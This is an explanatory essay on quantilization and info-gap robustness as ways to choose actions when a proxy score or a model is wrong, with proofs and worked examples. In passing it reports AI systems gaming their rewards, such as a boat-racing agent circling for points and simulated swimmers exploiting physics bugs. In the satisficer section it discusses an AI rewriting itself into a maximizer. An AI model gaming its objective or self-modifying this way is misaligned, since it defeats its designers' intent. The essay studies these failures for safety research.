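# What quantilization and info-gap robustness guarantee when a proxy or model is wrong

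## Wrong objectives, wrong models and what a guarantee can promise

Quantilization and info-gap robustness are two methods for choosing an action when the scores used to rank actions may be wrong. Engineers, public planners and designers of AI systems all face this problem. They score each available action, for example by expected profit, safety margin or reward in a simulator, and the standard advice is to take the action with the highest score. A quantilizer instead picks at random among the better-scoring actions in a collection that people already have reason to trust. This keeps the expected harm from errors in the score within a known multiple of the harm the trusted collection would cause anyway. An info-gap analyst works out how far the best estimate could be from the truth before each action failed to meet a stated requirement, and prefers the action that tolerates the most error.

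The proxy, U, is the score by which the decision maker ranks actions. The true value, V, is what the decision maker cares about and cannot compute in full. The hidden cost of an action is the amount by which its proxy overstates its true value, c = max(U − V, 0). An action with a score of 8 and a true value of 6 has a hidden cost of 2. If its true value were 9, its hidden cost would be zero, because the definition counts only overstatement.

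### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A score can measure the wrong thing. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes an AI system that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error, with the in-game score as its reward. It learned to travel in a small circle and hit the same boost repeatedly, because this scored best, and it never finished the race. He also describes simulated creatures that were rewarded for speed in the hope that they would walk, but evolved large legs and fell over. The predictions in these cases were good enough, but the objective left out something the designers wanted.

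The other error is in the model, which is whatever the decision maker uses to predict an action's effects. Carey also mentions simulated swimmers that obtained free energy by exploiting faults in how the software handled collisions and numerical integration. Fast swimming may have been exactly what the designers wanted, but the simulator mispredicted what those movements would achieve in water.

The distinction between a wrong model and a wrong objective matters for repair. An engineer can catch a model error by loading a beam until it bends and comparing the result with the prediction. The same test will usually miss an objective error, because the engineer judges the result by the same incomplete objective.

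An objective can also go wrong by omitting features of value, by giving the right features the wrong weights, or by tracking a stand-in that merely correlates with what matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper awaiting journal publication, Neth concentrates on omission, as when a university department counts publications and ignores their significance. Neth builds on a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who assume that every feature uses up some of a limited budget. Under that assumption, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level when the score is at its maximum. If an omitted feature were any higher, reducing it would free resources for a feature the score includes, and the score could still rise.

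In Neth's example with two features, x and y, true value is x + y, but the score counts only x. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. Maximizing the score leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point was (3, 3), but rises slightly from 4 if it was (2, 2). Maximizing an incomplete objective is therefore not always harmful. The result also depends on how good things were at the start and how far the neglected feature can fall.

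Info-gap theory grew out of concern about wrong models and data, and quantilization out of concern about wrong objectives. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed info-gap theory. According to Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?*, it began with the assay of material and moved on to mechanical systems and then to their reliability. Imperfect shapes, varying loads and unfamiliar materials make a mechanical system uncertain, and Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* explains that verifying a probability distribution for them can be hard. In his 1996 book on reliability, Ben-Haim therefore asked how wrong the models and data could be before a design failed to meet its specifications. He extended the question to decisions in general in books of 2001 and 2006. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society,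 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. The abstract, in MIRI's November 2015 announcement *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Despite these origins, both methods can apply to more than one kind of error. Hidden cost is a difference between two numbers, so it can come from a bad prediction as easily as from a bad objective. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues arrived at quantilization independently in 2017 while working on planning, where the proxy was the performance predicted by a learned world model.

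### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer’s curse* that the option with the highest score will, on average, turn out worse than its score, even when every score is an unbiased but noisy estimate. A score can be high because the option is good or because the error happened to be favourable, and picking the highest score selects for both.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a proof of one line. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

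U(i*) − V(i*) ≥ U(i*) − V(i′) ≥ U(i′) − V(i′).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than i′, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i*. The estimate for i′ is unbiased, so the last term averages to zero over the noise. The first term, which is the disappointment, therefore averages to zero or more.

Smith and Winkler took three options with identical true values and gave each an independent, normally distributed estimate. The expected disappointment was 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. It rose to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, so the winner's estimate becomes less believable as more options are compared. Disappointment is smaller when the estimates share an error, because that error raises or lowers them all together. For example, every plan for drilling an oil field may rely on the same guess about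 how much oil it holds. Disappointment also shrinks as the true values move apart. That pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their article, replacing figures from a faulty simulation.

The highest-scoring option is often still the right choice despite the optimizer's curse. If the noise is equally strong for every option and the options are otherwise alike, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the only mistake would be to take the estimate at face value. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls unusually high estimates back toward that expectation. Choosing by the corrected estimates removes the expected disappointment.

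Sometimes the correction improves the choice as well. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe true values with a variance of 1 and estimates that are exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. If the true values cluster around zero, an option estimated at 11 is almost certainly worth 1 and an option estimated at −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so the second is the better choice despite its much lower estimate.

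The remedy needs probability distributions for the true values and for the errors, and Ben-Haim objects that the decision maker may have no good source for these distributions. Demski and Garrabrant add that the calculation is very often intractable, and that its result can be trusted only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

### Goodhart's law at the extremes

A proxy can have worse problems than noise. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Most people now know it in Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

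Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The optimizer's curse is an example of the regressional variant. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and in the adversarial variant, another agent with different aims exploits the measure. In the extremal variant, which is the most relevant to maximizing a score, the search for high scores leads into a region where the old relation between score and value no longer holds.

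This can happen because the score came from a simplification that was accurate only where people had data. For example, someone fits a straight line to a curved relation. The curvature is negligible among ordinary cases, but the maximizer selects cases where it dominates. This can also happen because the relation itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as a proxy that equals the true value plus one constant up to a threshold, and plus a different constant above it. A wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance behaves roughly this way. Below the tolerance, its readings are a sound guide to storm damage, and no amount of data from calm days would reveal the fault.

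The extremal variant is hard to catch because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a weak search may show no breakdown while a stronger search over the same options fails abruptly. A high correlation between score and value across ordinary actions is weak evidence that the highest-scoring actions are also valuable, because extreme cases are rare and contribute little to the correlation.

How weakly the proxy tracks the true value among top-scoring options depends on how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as the true value plus an independent error and study the top-scoring fraction of options as that fraction shrinks. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between true value and proxy score within that group falls toward zero extremely slowly, and stricter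 selection keeps raising the average true value. When the true value is bounded and the errors are exponentially distributed, the average true value rises and then levels off. When the true value is bounded and the errors follow a power law, so that very large errors are rare but far from negligible, the correlation turns negative and stricter selection lowers the average true value.

For the power-law case, they derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With an overall correlation of 0.9 between proxy and true value, one should not select more narrowly than the top 49 per cent. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not a general rule, because they depend on the assumed shape of the errors and on the errors being independent of the true value, but they show that a proxy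 can look excellent by the usual statistics and still be unfit for maximizing.

### What a guarantee is

A decision maker who doesn't know where the score fails may still know something about how badly it can fail. For both methods, a guarantee is a conclusion that holds for every error in a stated set, given stated assumptions, so the decision maker doesn't need to know which error is the real one. If the real error lies outside the set, or if an assumption is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the guarantee gives no reason to believe it.

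Carey writes true performance as the proxy plus an unknown term, restricts which unknown terms are possible, and judges each strategy by its worst expected performance across the permitted terms. He also observes that without a restriction no strategy can assure good performance, because for any action a strategy might take, some unknown term makes that action a disaster. Every guarantee about a faulty proxy therefore depends on a restriction that somebody must defend on other grounds. Permitting a wider set of unknown terms is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion.

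Ten actions are enough to show what such a restriction might look like. Their proxy scores run from 1 to 10. The base distribution, γ, is a probability distribution over actions whose average hidden cost the decision maker trusts to be small, for instance because it reflects what competent people do. Here γ gives each of the ten actions a probability of 0.1. Now let the top action alone have a hidden cost of 5, while the other nine scores are accurate. The average hidden cost under γ is

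0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5.

The assumed upper limit on this average is the base cost, k, so a decision maker who assumed k = 0.5 would be exactly right. A maximizer takes the top-scoring action, expects 10 and gets 5. Drawing an action from γ without looking at the scores also yields a true value of 5 on average, so the maximizer gains nothing from the scores in this case, even though the action with a score of 9 has a true value of 9.

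The average limits the total hidden cost but not how it is distributed among the actions. If the same total is spread evenly, with 0.5 on each action, the maximizer gets 9.5. If it all falls on the action with a score of 1, the maximizer gets the full 10. All three arrangements have a base cost of 0.5, so a decision maker who knows only that figure cannot tell which one applies.

A worst-case bound might instead limit the hidden cost of every action to 5. That rules out a catastrophe on any single action, but all ten could still have a hidden cost of 5, which would make the average 5 instead of 0.5. By contrast, a bound of 0.5 on the average over a thousand equally likely actions allows one of them to have a hidden cost of 500. A random draw would pick that action only one time in a thousand, but a maximizer would pick it every time if it had the highest score.

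Demski and Garrabrant compare the position to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, although nobody has inspected any particular apple. If hidden cost averages at most 0.5 under γ, a single draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of a hidden cost of 5 or more, since any higher chance would by itself push the average above 0.5. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on the stakes. An investor with many small investments can accept it, but the builder of a bridge would more likely set a requirement, the lowest acceptable outcome, and ask how much error the design can tolerate before the outcome falls below it.

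## The case for quantilization, which trusts a distribution of actions

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer to benefit from the proxy scores while keeping most of the safety of a random draw from the base distribution γ. She showed that drawing only from the top-scoring tenth of γ can multiply the expected harm by at most ten, whatever the harm is and whichever actions cause it.

She was concerned about AI systems capable enough to find plans that their designers had never considered. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) imagine asking such a system for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might propose renting computers to search through possible remedies, or filling the world with robotic laboratories that work fast and damage the biosphere. They use the term "mild optimization" for the problem of designing systems that pursue a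 goal "without trying too hard", so that a system stops once it has achieved the goal fairly well instead of continuing to search for the best possible score.

They also argue that any safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. Quantilization does well by this standard because a more powerful search may change which actions rank highest, but it does not change the limit of ten times the expected harm.

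### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer works down the list of actions from the highest proxy score to the lowest, adding up their probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. It then draws one of these actions at random, keeping their relative probabilities. An action a that lies wholly inside the top fraction therefore has probability

Q(a) = γ(a)/q,

and an action below the cut-off has probability zero. If the cut-off falls partway through an action's share of γ, that action receives whatever probability the higher-scoring ones have left over. Actions with equal scores can go in any order.

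In the example with ten equally likely actions scored from 1 to 10, a 0.3-quantilizer picks the actions scored 8, 9 and 10 with probability one third each. A 0.25-quantilizer picks the actions scored 9 and 10 with probability 0.4 each and the action scored 8 with probability 0.2.

The probabilities under γ matter more when they are unequal. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that must reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. Under an imperfect objective, this plan might score highest. Suppose γ reflects what people would do, and people would choose such a plan one time in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer would then choose it at most one time in ten thousand, even if the plan scored highest.

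At q = 1 the top fraction is all of γ, so the quantilizer ignores the scores and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action in γ's support (the actions with positive probability under γ). With the ten actions, this happens once q falls to 0.1. Even then, the quantilizer differs from an unrestricted maximizer because it never takes an action that γ excludes.

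Quantilization doesn't require a formula for γ. An engineer who can sample from γ might draw a thousand actions, score them, keep the best hundred and pick one at random, which approximates a 0.1-quantilizer. Carey describes a version in which a system learning from human demonstrations ranks them by proxy reward and imitates only those in the top fraction. A very small q requires many samples, since finding even one action in the top millionth takes about a million draws.

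### Why expected cost rises by at most 1/q

The proof starts from a limit on individual probabilities. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Actions above the cut-off meet this limit exactly, and actions below it have probability zero. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. It and the actions above it have a total probability of at least q under γ, so their limits add up to at least 1. The remaining probability is therefore no more than the cut-off action's limit.

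Now let c be any function that assigns each action a cost of zero or more. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing from γ. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Multiplying by the cost preserves the inequality only because no cost is negative, which is one reason to count only overstatement as hidden cost.

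If the average hidden cost under γ is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. The true value of an action is never lower than its proxy score minus its hidden cost, so

average V ≥ average U − k/q,

where both averages are over the quantilizer's own choices. This is the guaranteed value. Some actions may be better than their scores, but the guarantee gives no credit for that.

The same inequality limits the probability of a disaster. Let the cost be 1 for every action that would cause the disaster and 0 for every other action, so that the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If a draw from γ leads to disaster one time in ten thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in a thousand. For a quantilizer with q = 0.0001, the upper bound on that probability is 1, so the inequality provides no useful limit.

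The cost function appears only in the proof, so the designer doesn't have to write it down and the quantilizer doesn't have to estimate it. The same random draw satisfies the inequality for every possible cost function. In MIRI's example of a system that trades on the stock market, a designer who relied on penalties would have to define a market crash, predict which trades might cause one, and repeat the work for every other harm. With a quantilizer, the designer would instead need a base distribution of trades that seldom cause serious harm of any kind.

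No one has to certify individual trades either. Some trades in γ may be terrible, as long as they are rare enough for the average cost to stay low. A long record of ordinary trading could support a claim about that average even if nobody could say which trades were dangerous.

The guarantee also requires little trust in the ranking. If the harm is defined without reference to the score, such as the number of people injured, the limit of 1/q holds for any ranking, including one that an enemy designed to put the most harmful actions first. A bad proxy can waste the chance to improve on γ, but it cannot push the expected number of injuries past the limit. Hidden cost, however, depends on the proxy itself because it compares U with V, so a proxy that overstates the value of common actions has a higher base cost k.

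MIRI mentions an extension called targeted-impact quantilization, in which the designer specifies a restricted domain where the quantilizer must have a low impact, rather than requiring a low impact everywhere. Taylor hoped that such a system could get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization without the downsides rising in proportion.

### Why no other rule can promise more

If the designer knows only the average cost under γ, no rule can achieve higher scores than quantilization with the same limit on cost.

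Consider a rule S that exceeds the limit on a single action a*, so that S(a*) > γ(a*)/q. The whole of the hidden cost could lie on that action. Let c(a*) = k/γ(a*), and let every other action have a cost of zero. The average under γ is then exactly k, so the designer's assumption holds. But the expected cost of S is

S(a*) × k/γ(a*) > k/q.

A rule that exceeds the limit for even one action therefore violates the guarantee for at least one cost function that the designer has no grounds to exclude. If γ(a*) is zero, a hidden cost on a* doesn't change the average under γ, no matter how large that cost is, so no finite bound can be guaranteed.

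Every acceptable rule must therefore keep S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, and the designer wants the one with the highest average score. Suppose a rule gives some probability to an action scored 6 while an action scored 10 is still below its limit. Moving one percentage point of probability from the first to the second raises the average score by 0.04 and breaks no limit. The designer can repeat such moves until no more are possible, with the highest-scoring actions at their limits, and the resulting rule is the q-quantilizer.

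Carey's version of the theorem applies to any rule that stays within γ's support, even one that wasn't designed with a particular q in mind. If the largest ratio between the rule's probability for an action and γ's is 1/q, there is a permitted cost function under which the rule's expected true value is no higher than the q-quantilizer's guaranteed value. So, of all such rules, one of the quantilizers has the best worst-case guarantee over the permitted errors.

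This explains why the quantilizer has to randomize. Many learning methods combine imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two objectives. Carey points out that if such a method ends by choosing a single best action, its losses can be unlimited when actions form a continuum, as the angles of a robot's joint do. Each exact angle has zero probability under the base distribution, so the chosen angle could carry an arbitrarily large loss without affecting the average loss under that distribution.

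Randomizing is not enough by itself. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly add a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. Suppose a system follows the base distribution 95 per cent of the time and spends the other 5 per cent on one action that has a base probability of one in a million. Its divergence is about 0.49, while a 0.1-quantilizer that cuts γ cleanly has a divergence of about 2.30, so by this measure the first system stays much closer to the base. Yet it takes the rare action 50,000 times as often as the base does. If that action carries all the cost, the first system multiplies expected cost by 50,000, while the quantilizer multiplies it by at most 10.

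The optimality result holds only if the designer knows nothing about the costs beyond k. Suppose k is 0.5 in the ten-action example, and the designer also knows that no action has a hidden cost above 2. Taking the action scored 10 then guarantees a value of 8, which is more than any quantilizer can guarantee from k alone.

### Ten actions with a base cost of 0.5

Without that extra knowledge, the designer must choose q by weighing higher scores against a larger multiple of the base cost. These are the guaranteed values for the ten actions:

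| q | Actions in the draw, by score | Average proxy score | k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.4 | 7 to 10 | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.3 | 8 to 10 | 9.0 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| 0.2 | 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 only | 10.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Imitation and maximization both guarantee a value of 5. The maximizer's average score is 4.5 points higher than imitation's, but its possible hidden cost is also 4.5 points higher. Going from q = 1 to q = 0.5 adds 2.5 to the average score and only 0.5 to the possible cost. Going from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to the average score and 2.5 to the possible cost. Each time q falls by 0.1, the average score rises by half a point, while the possible cost, k/q, rises by a larger amount than in the previous step, so the best choice is somewhere between imitation and maximization.

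There is a simple way to find it. The guaranteed value can also be written as

(the sum of γ(a)U(a) over the actions in the draw − k)/q.

Written this way, the guaranteed value behaves like a running average, and adding an action raises it exactly when that action's score is above the current value. The designer can therefore start with the highest-scoring action and keep adding actions until the next one would not raise the guaranteed value. With only the actions scored 9 and 10, the guaranteed value is 7. Adding the action scored 8 raises it to 7.33, but also adding the action scored 7 would lower it. Values of q between those in the table give no higher guaranteed value than q = 0.3.

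The same test shows when imitation or taking only the top action has the best guarantee. Imitation does when even the lowest-scoring action is worth including, which happens when the average score under γ exceeds the lowest score by no more than k. With scores from 1 to 10, k would have to be at least 4.5. A designer with those scores should take only the top action if k is at most 0.1, because above that its guaranteed value falls below 9 and the action scored 9 is worth adding. Imitation becomes best at a lower k when the scores are closer together. If they ran from 5.1 to 6.0 in steps of 0.1, their average would be 5.55, which is 0.45 above the lowest score, so imitation would be best with a k of 0.5.

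The guaranteed value is a minimum, and the actual result depends on which actions carry the hidden cost. If the action scored 10 carries all of it, the 0.3-quantilizer's expected true value is 7.33, the guaranteed minimum. The expected value is 8.5 if the cost is spread evenly, and 9 if the action scored 1 carries all of it. The quantilizer beats imitation in all three cases, but in the last two its expected value is one point below the maximizer's.

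The figures in the table require a number for k, but the limit on the ratio holds without one. A designer who cannot estimate the base cost but would accept ten times the expected harm of ordinary human choices can therefore set q = 0.1. However, the designer then cannot know whether the higher scores are worth the added risk.

How much quantilization can achieve depends on how often good actions occur under γ. Judged by the proxy, a 0.01-quantilizer does about as well as a typical choice from the best 1% of human choices. In many tasks that would be a large improvement, and a limit on expected cost of 100 times the base cost would be tolerable. But if people would find an adequate plan only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer would need q close to one billionth to choose such plans reliably, and the limit on its expected cost would be about a billion times the base cost. The title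 of Taylor's paper accordingly describes quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers "for limited optimization".

### Why a bare threshold is not enough

A satisficer searches for any action that reaches a target, called an aspiration level, instead of trying to optimize. This looks like a simpler way to avoid extremes. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955, according to *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. The survey reports that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known but can be highly effective under uncertainty. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing.

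A threshold alone puts no useful limit on hidden cost, because it determines which actions are acceptable but not how to choose among them. With a threshold of 8 in the ten-action example, a satisficer that always took the action scored 10 would have a guaranteed value of 5, the same as a maximizer. One that always took the action scored 8 would have a guaranteed value of only 3, since that action might carry the entire hidden cost. The 0.3-quantilizer accepts the same three actions but has a guaranteed value of 7.33, solely because it chooses among them at random in proportion to γ.

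A satisficer could copy that random draw, but its threshold might still be a poor guide to risk. If only one in a million actions drawn from γ would reach the target, drawing at random from the acceptable actions is the same as quantilizing with q equal to one millionth. A designer can therefore fix the multiple of the base cost by choosing q instead of a target score, but won't know in advance how high the score will be.

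Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, raised another objection. He considered an AI system that can modify itself and accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a given level. If this satisficer has any other acceptable plan, turning itself into a maximizer with the same scoring function is acceptable too, because the maximizer's expected score would be at least as high. For a system that can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simplest acceptable plan. Building a separate maximizer would work equally well.

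In the discussion below the post, several readers objected that a satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason to change. The objection is fair, because Armstrong's general argument shows that the change is permitted and perhaps convenient, not that it is necessary. But one reader, BruceyB, gave an example where it is necessary. A satisficer needs an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. A coin toss decides whether it receives 8 paperclips or goes on to a final round, where the host offers 9 and then, if it declines, 10. The satisficer knows that it would accept the 9, so its expected prize is only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer before the toss.

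Another reader correctly replied that a satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance could plan to decline the 9, with no rewriting. But in this game such a satisficer behaves exactly as a maximizer would, so the reply is little reassurance. Capping the score, so that paperclips beyond the target count for nothing, doesn't help either. Armstrong classes such a system as a maximizer with a bounded scoring function, and he notes that it might obsessively keep counting the paperclips it already had.

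Taylor answers, according to MIRI, that maximizing may be an effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. A satisficer can accept any plan that reaches the target, including handing the task to a maximizer. A quantilizer may well rank that plan first, because a maximizer would score highly, but its probability of choosing the plan is at most 1/q times the plan's probability under γ. If γ describes people who would build an unrestricted maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would build one at most once in ten thousand.

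The reply is sound, but it shows only that delegation would be rare, unless γ gives it a probability of zero. The reply also depends on what people ordinarily do. Engineers hand problems to optimization software every day, so a base distribution drawn from their work would give some forms of delegation a substantial probability. The quantilizer would then delegate often too, and the designer would have to rely on whatever evidence there was that such delegation had done little harm.

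## The case for info-gap robustness, which trusts an estimate and a measure of distance

A quantilizer's designer needs a record of similar decisions to build the base distribution. People who plan an unusual bridge or manage a nearly extinct species have no such record, but they usually have an estimate of the facts and a minimum result they need. An info-gap analysis starts from these.

Ben-Haim's *What Strategic Planners Need to Know in the Age of Uncertainty* defines an info-gap as the disparity between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. Ben-Haim takes from the economist Frank Knight a distinction between risk, for which people have probabilities, and true uncertainty, for which they have no objective way to measure them. Quality-control data support a probability that an air filter is faulty, but no comparable data support one for next year's inventions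 or for an ambush. Ben-Haim argues that more research cannot always close the gap, because people act on what they know, and nobody can know today what somebody will discover tomorrow.

Ben-Haim does not object to optimization where reliable probabilities exist, and says that nobody needs info-gap theory there. He is concerned with planners who have only a doubtful model. If they choose the action with the best predicted outcome, they rely completely on the prediction. If they guard against the worst case, they need to know how bad things could get, which may be just as uncertain. Ben-Haim proposes that they leave the size of the error open and fix the result they require, such as a break-even return or a legal minimum. They then choose the action that can tolerate the largest error and still achieve that result. He calls this robust satisficing.

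### The model, the requirement and the sets of possible errors

*Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) sets out the three ingredients of an info-gap analysis. The system model predicts the outcome R(a, m) of action a when m is the true description of the uncertain facts. Here m may be a number, a list of numbers or a curve, such as the demand for a product at every price. The nominal model, m₀, is the best estimate of m.

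The second ingredient is the requirement r_c, the lowest acceptable outcome. If smaller outcomes are better, as with costs, r_c is the highest acceptable outcome, and the inequalities below are reversed.

The third ingredient is a family of sets, N(h), with one set for each horizon of uncertainty h. Each set contains every m within a distance h of the estimate, by the analyst's measure of distance. The analyst doesn't know how far the truth is from the estimate, and so can't say which of the sets contain it.

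Suppose an engineer estimates that a footbridge can carry 120 tonnes and that the heaviest crowd will weigh 80 tonnes. The outcome is the margin between the two, which is predicted to be 40 tonnes. The engineer measures error as a fraction of each estimate, so N(0.1) contains every pairing of a strength from 108 to 132 tonnes with a load from 72 to 88 tonnes.

Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, states the basic rule for such a family, called nesting, and a second rule that most applications also obey, called contraction:

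- Nesting: N(h) ⊆ N(h′) whenever h ≤ h′.
- Contraction: N(0) = {m₀}.

Nesting means that a larger horizon can only add possibilities, so the worst outcome cannot improve as h grows. An action that fails at one horizon therefore fails at every larger one. Contraction means that the estimate is the only possibility at a horizon of zero, so the worst outcome equals the predicted one. In many applications, the sets also grow in proportion to h, as they do for the footbridge. The family usually has no largest set. Where it does, the limit comes from a definition or from physics, as when a probability cannot exceed one or a mass cannot be negative.

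The robustness of an action is the largest horizon at which its worst outcome still meets the requirement:

ĥ(a, r_c) = max { h : R(a, m) ≥ r_c for every m in N(h) }.

If an action misses the requirement even when the estimate is exactly right, Ben-Haim sets its robustness to zero.

For the footbridge, the worst case at horizon h combines a strength of 120(1 − h) with a load of 80(1 + h), which leaves a margin of 40 − 200h. If the engineer requires only that the margin not be negative, the robustness is 0.2. If both estimates were wrong by 20 per cent in the dangerous direction, strength and load would both be 96 tonnes, and the bridge would still hold.

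This figure depends on how the engineer measures distance as well as on the estimates. If laboratory tests have made the strength fairly certain but the load is little more than a guess, the engineer might let the load vary twice as much as the strength at each horizon. The worst margin then becomes 40 − 280h, and the robustness drops to 0.14, although neither estimate has changed. Comparing the robustness of two bridges is therefore meaningful only if the engineer uses the same scale of error for both.

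### What the guarantee covers

If the true m lies anywhere in N(ĥ), the action delivers at least r_c, because by definition every m in that set gives an acceptable outcome. Any combination of errors up to 20 per cent is safe, so the engineer need not know whether the estimates are too high or too low, or whether weak bridges tend to attract heavy crowds.

Some errors larger than ĥ would make the action fail, but the actual error may not be one of them. If a bridge were 40 per cent stronger than estimated, its strength would lie well outside N(0.2), but it would still stand under the expected load.

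The guarantee does not give a probability that the error is smaller than ĥ. Ben-Haim (2010) stresses that an info-gap model contains no information about which members of a set are more likely. It does not treat them as equally likely either, since a uniform distribution is itself a claim about probabilities. A robustness of 0.2 therefore does not imply an 80 per cent chance of success, or any other probability. The engineer must use other knowledge to judge whether errors of 20 per cent are plausible, and Ben-Haim accepts that deciding how much robustness is enough is a value judgement. Critics dispute whether the rule is anything more than maximin. They also dispute, as Sniedovich (2012) does in *Fooled by local robustness*, whether a test that starts from a poor estimate is any use against severe uncertainty.

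### Why the predicted outcome has no robustness

Raising the requirement can never increase an action's robustness. If the footbridge keeps a margin of at least 20 tonnes at some horizon, it also keeps the margin above zero at that horizon. Its robustness is 0.2 for a required margin of zero, 0.1 for 20 tonnes, and zero for 40 tonnes. The predicted margin is 40 tonnes, so an engineer who needs all of it has no room for unfavourable error.

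The same holds whenever arbitrarily small errors could make the outcome worse than predicted. *Model-Based Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2016) concludes from this that only sub-optimal outcomes are reliable against modelling error.

This result concerns the outcome that the decision maker insists on, and it doesn't rule out the action with the best prediction. A bridge with the highest predicted margin may also be the most robust choice for every lower required margin. In that case, an optimizer and a robust satisficer would build the same bridge. They disagree only when a better prediction comes with greater sensitivity to error.

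### How a lower-scoring action can become the better choice

Suppose action A has a predicted score of 10 and action B has a predicted score of 8. At horizon h, A's score could be wrong by up to 5h and B's by up to h. Their worst scores are therefore 10 − 5h and 8 − h. Setting each equal to the requirement and solving for h gives

ĥ(A, r_c) = (10 − r_c)/5 and ĥ(B, r_c) = 8 − r_c,

with zero in place of any negative value.

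| Requirement r_c | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| 7.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | equal |
| 7.8 | 0.44 | 0.20 | A |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | equal |

The robust satisficer prefers B when the requirement is below 7.5 and A when it is between 7.5 and 10. Ben-Haim calls this change a reversal of preference. Someone who maximizes the predicted score chooses A whatever the requirement is. Ben-Haim proves that, when the worst outcome falls linearly as h grows, the robustness curves of two options cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better prediction is also more sensitive to error.

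The crossing point depends on the scale of error. If A's score could be wrong by only twice as much as B's, instead of five times as much, the curves would cross at a requirement of 6. A decision maker who needed a score of 7 would then switch from B to A, even though the predictions and the requirement had not changed.

Ben-Haim often presents the reversal as a dilemma about innovation, where the new option is more promising but less well understood. In one of his examples, a poor farming community needs 1,171 kilograms of wheat per hectare to survive. Traditional methods reach that yield with a probability of 0.95, which means a catastrophic harvest about once in 20 years, and field data support this figure well. New strains, irrigation and machinery would raise the estimated probability to 0.9967, or one catastrophe in about 303 years. But that estimate depends on how often the new crops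 would fail badly, and nobody has enough experience with them to know.

If the planners require a survival probability of 0.95 or less, the traditional methods have unlimited robustness, since Ben-Haim treats their probability as known. If the planners require anything higher, those methods have no robustness, and innovation is the only option left. Its robustness shrinks to zero as the requirement approaches 0.9967. The recommendation can therefore change when the requirement moves from 0.95 to 0.951, a difference few planners could defend. Ben-Haim advises decision makers to look at the whole curve and choose the requirement and the action together, rather than fix the requirement in advance. The planners can then see the jump, but they still have to decide whether to require more than 0.95.

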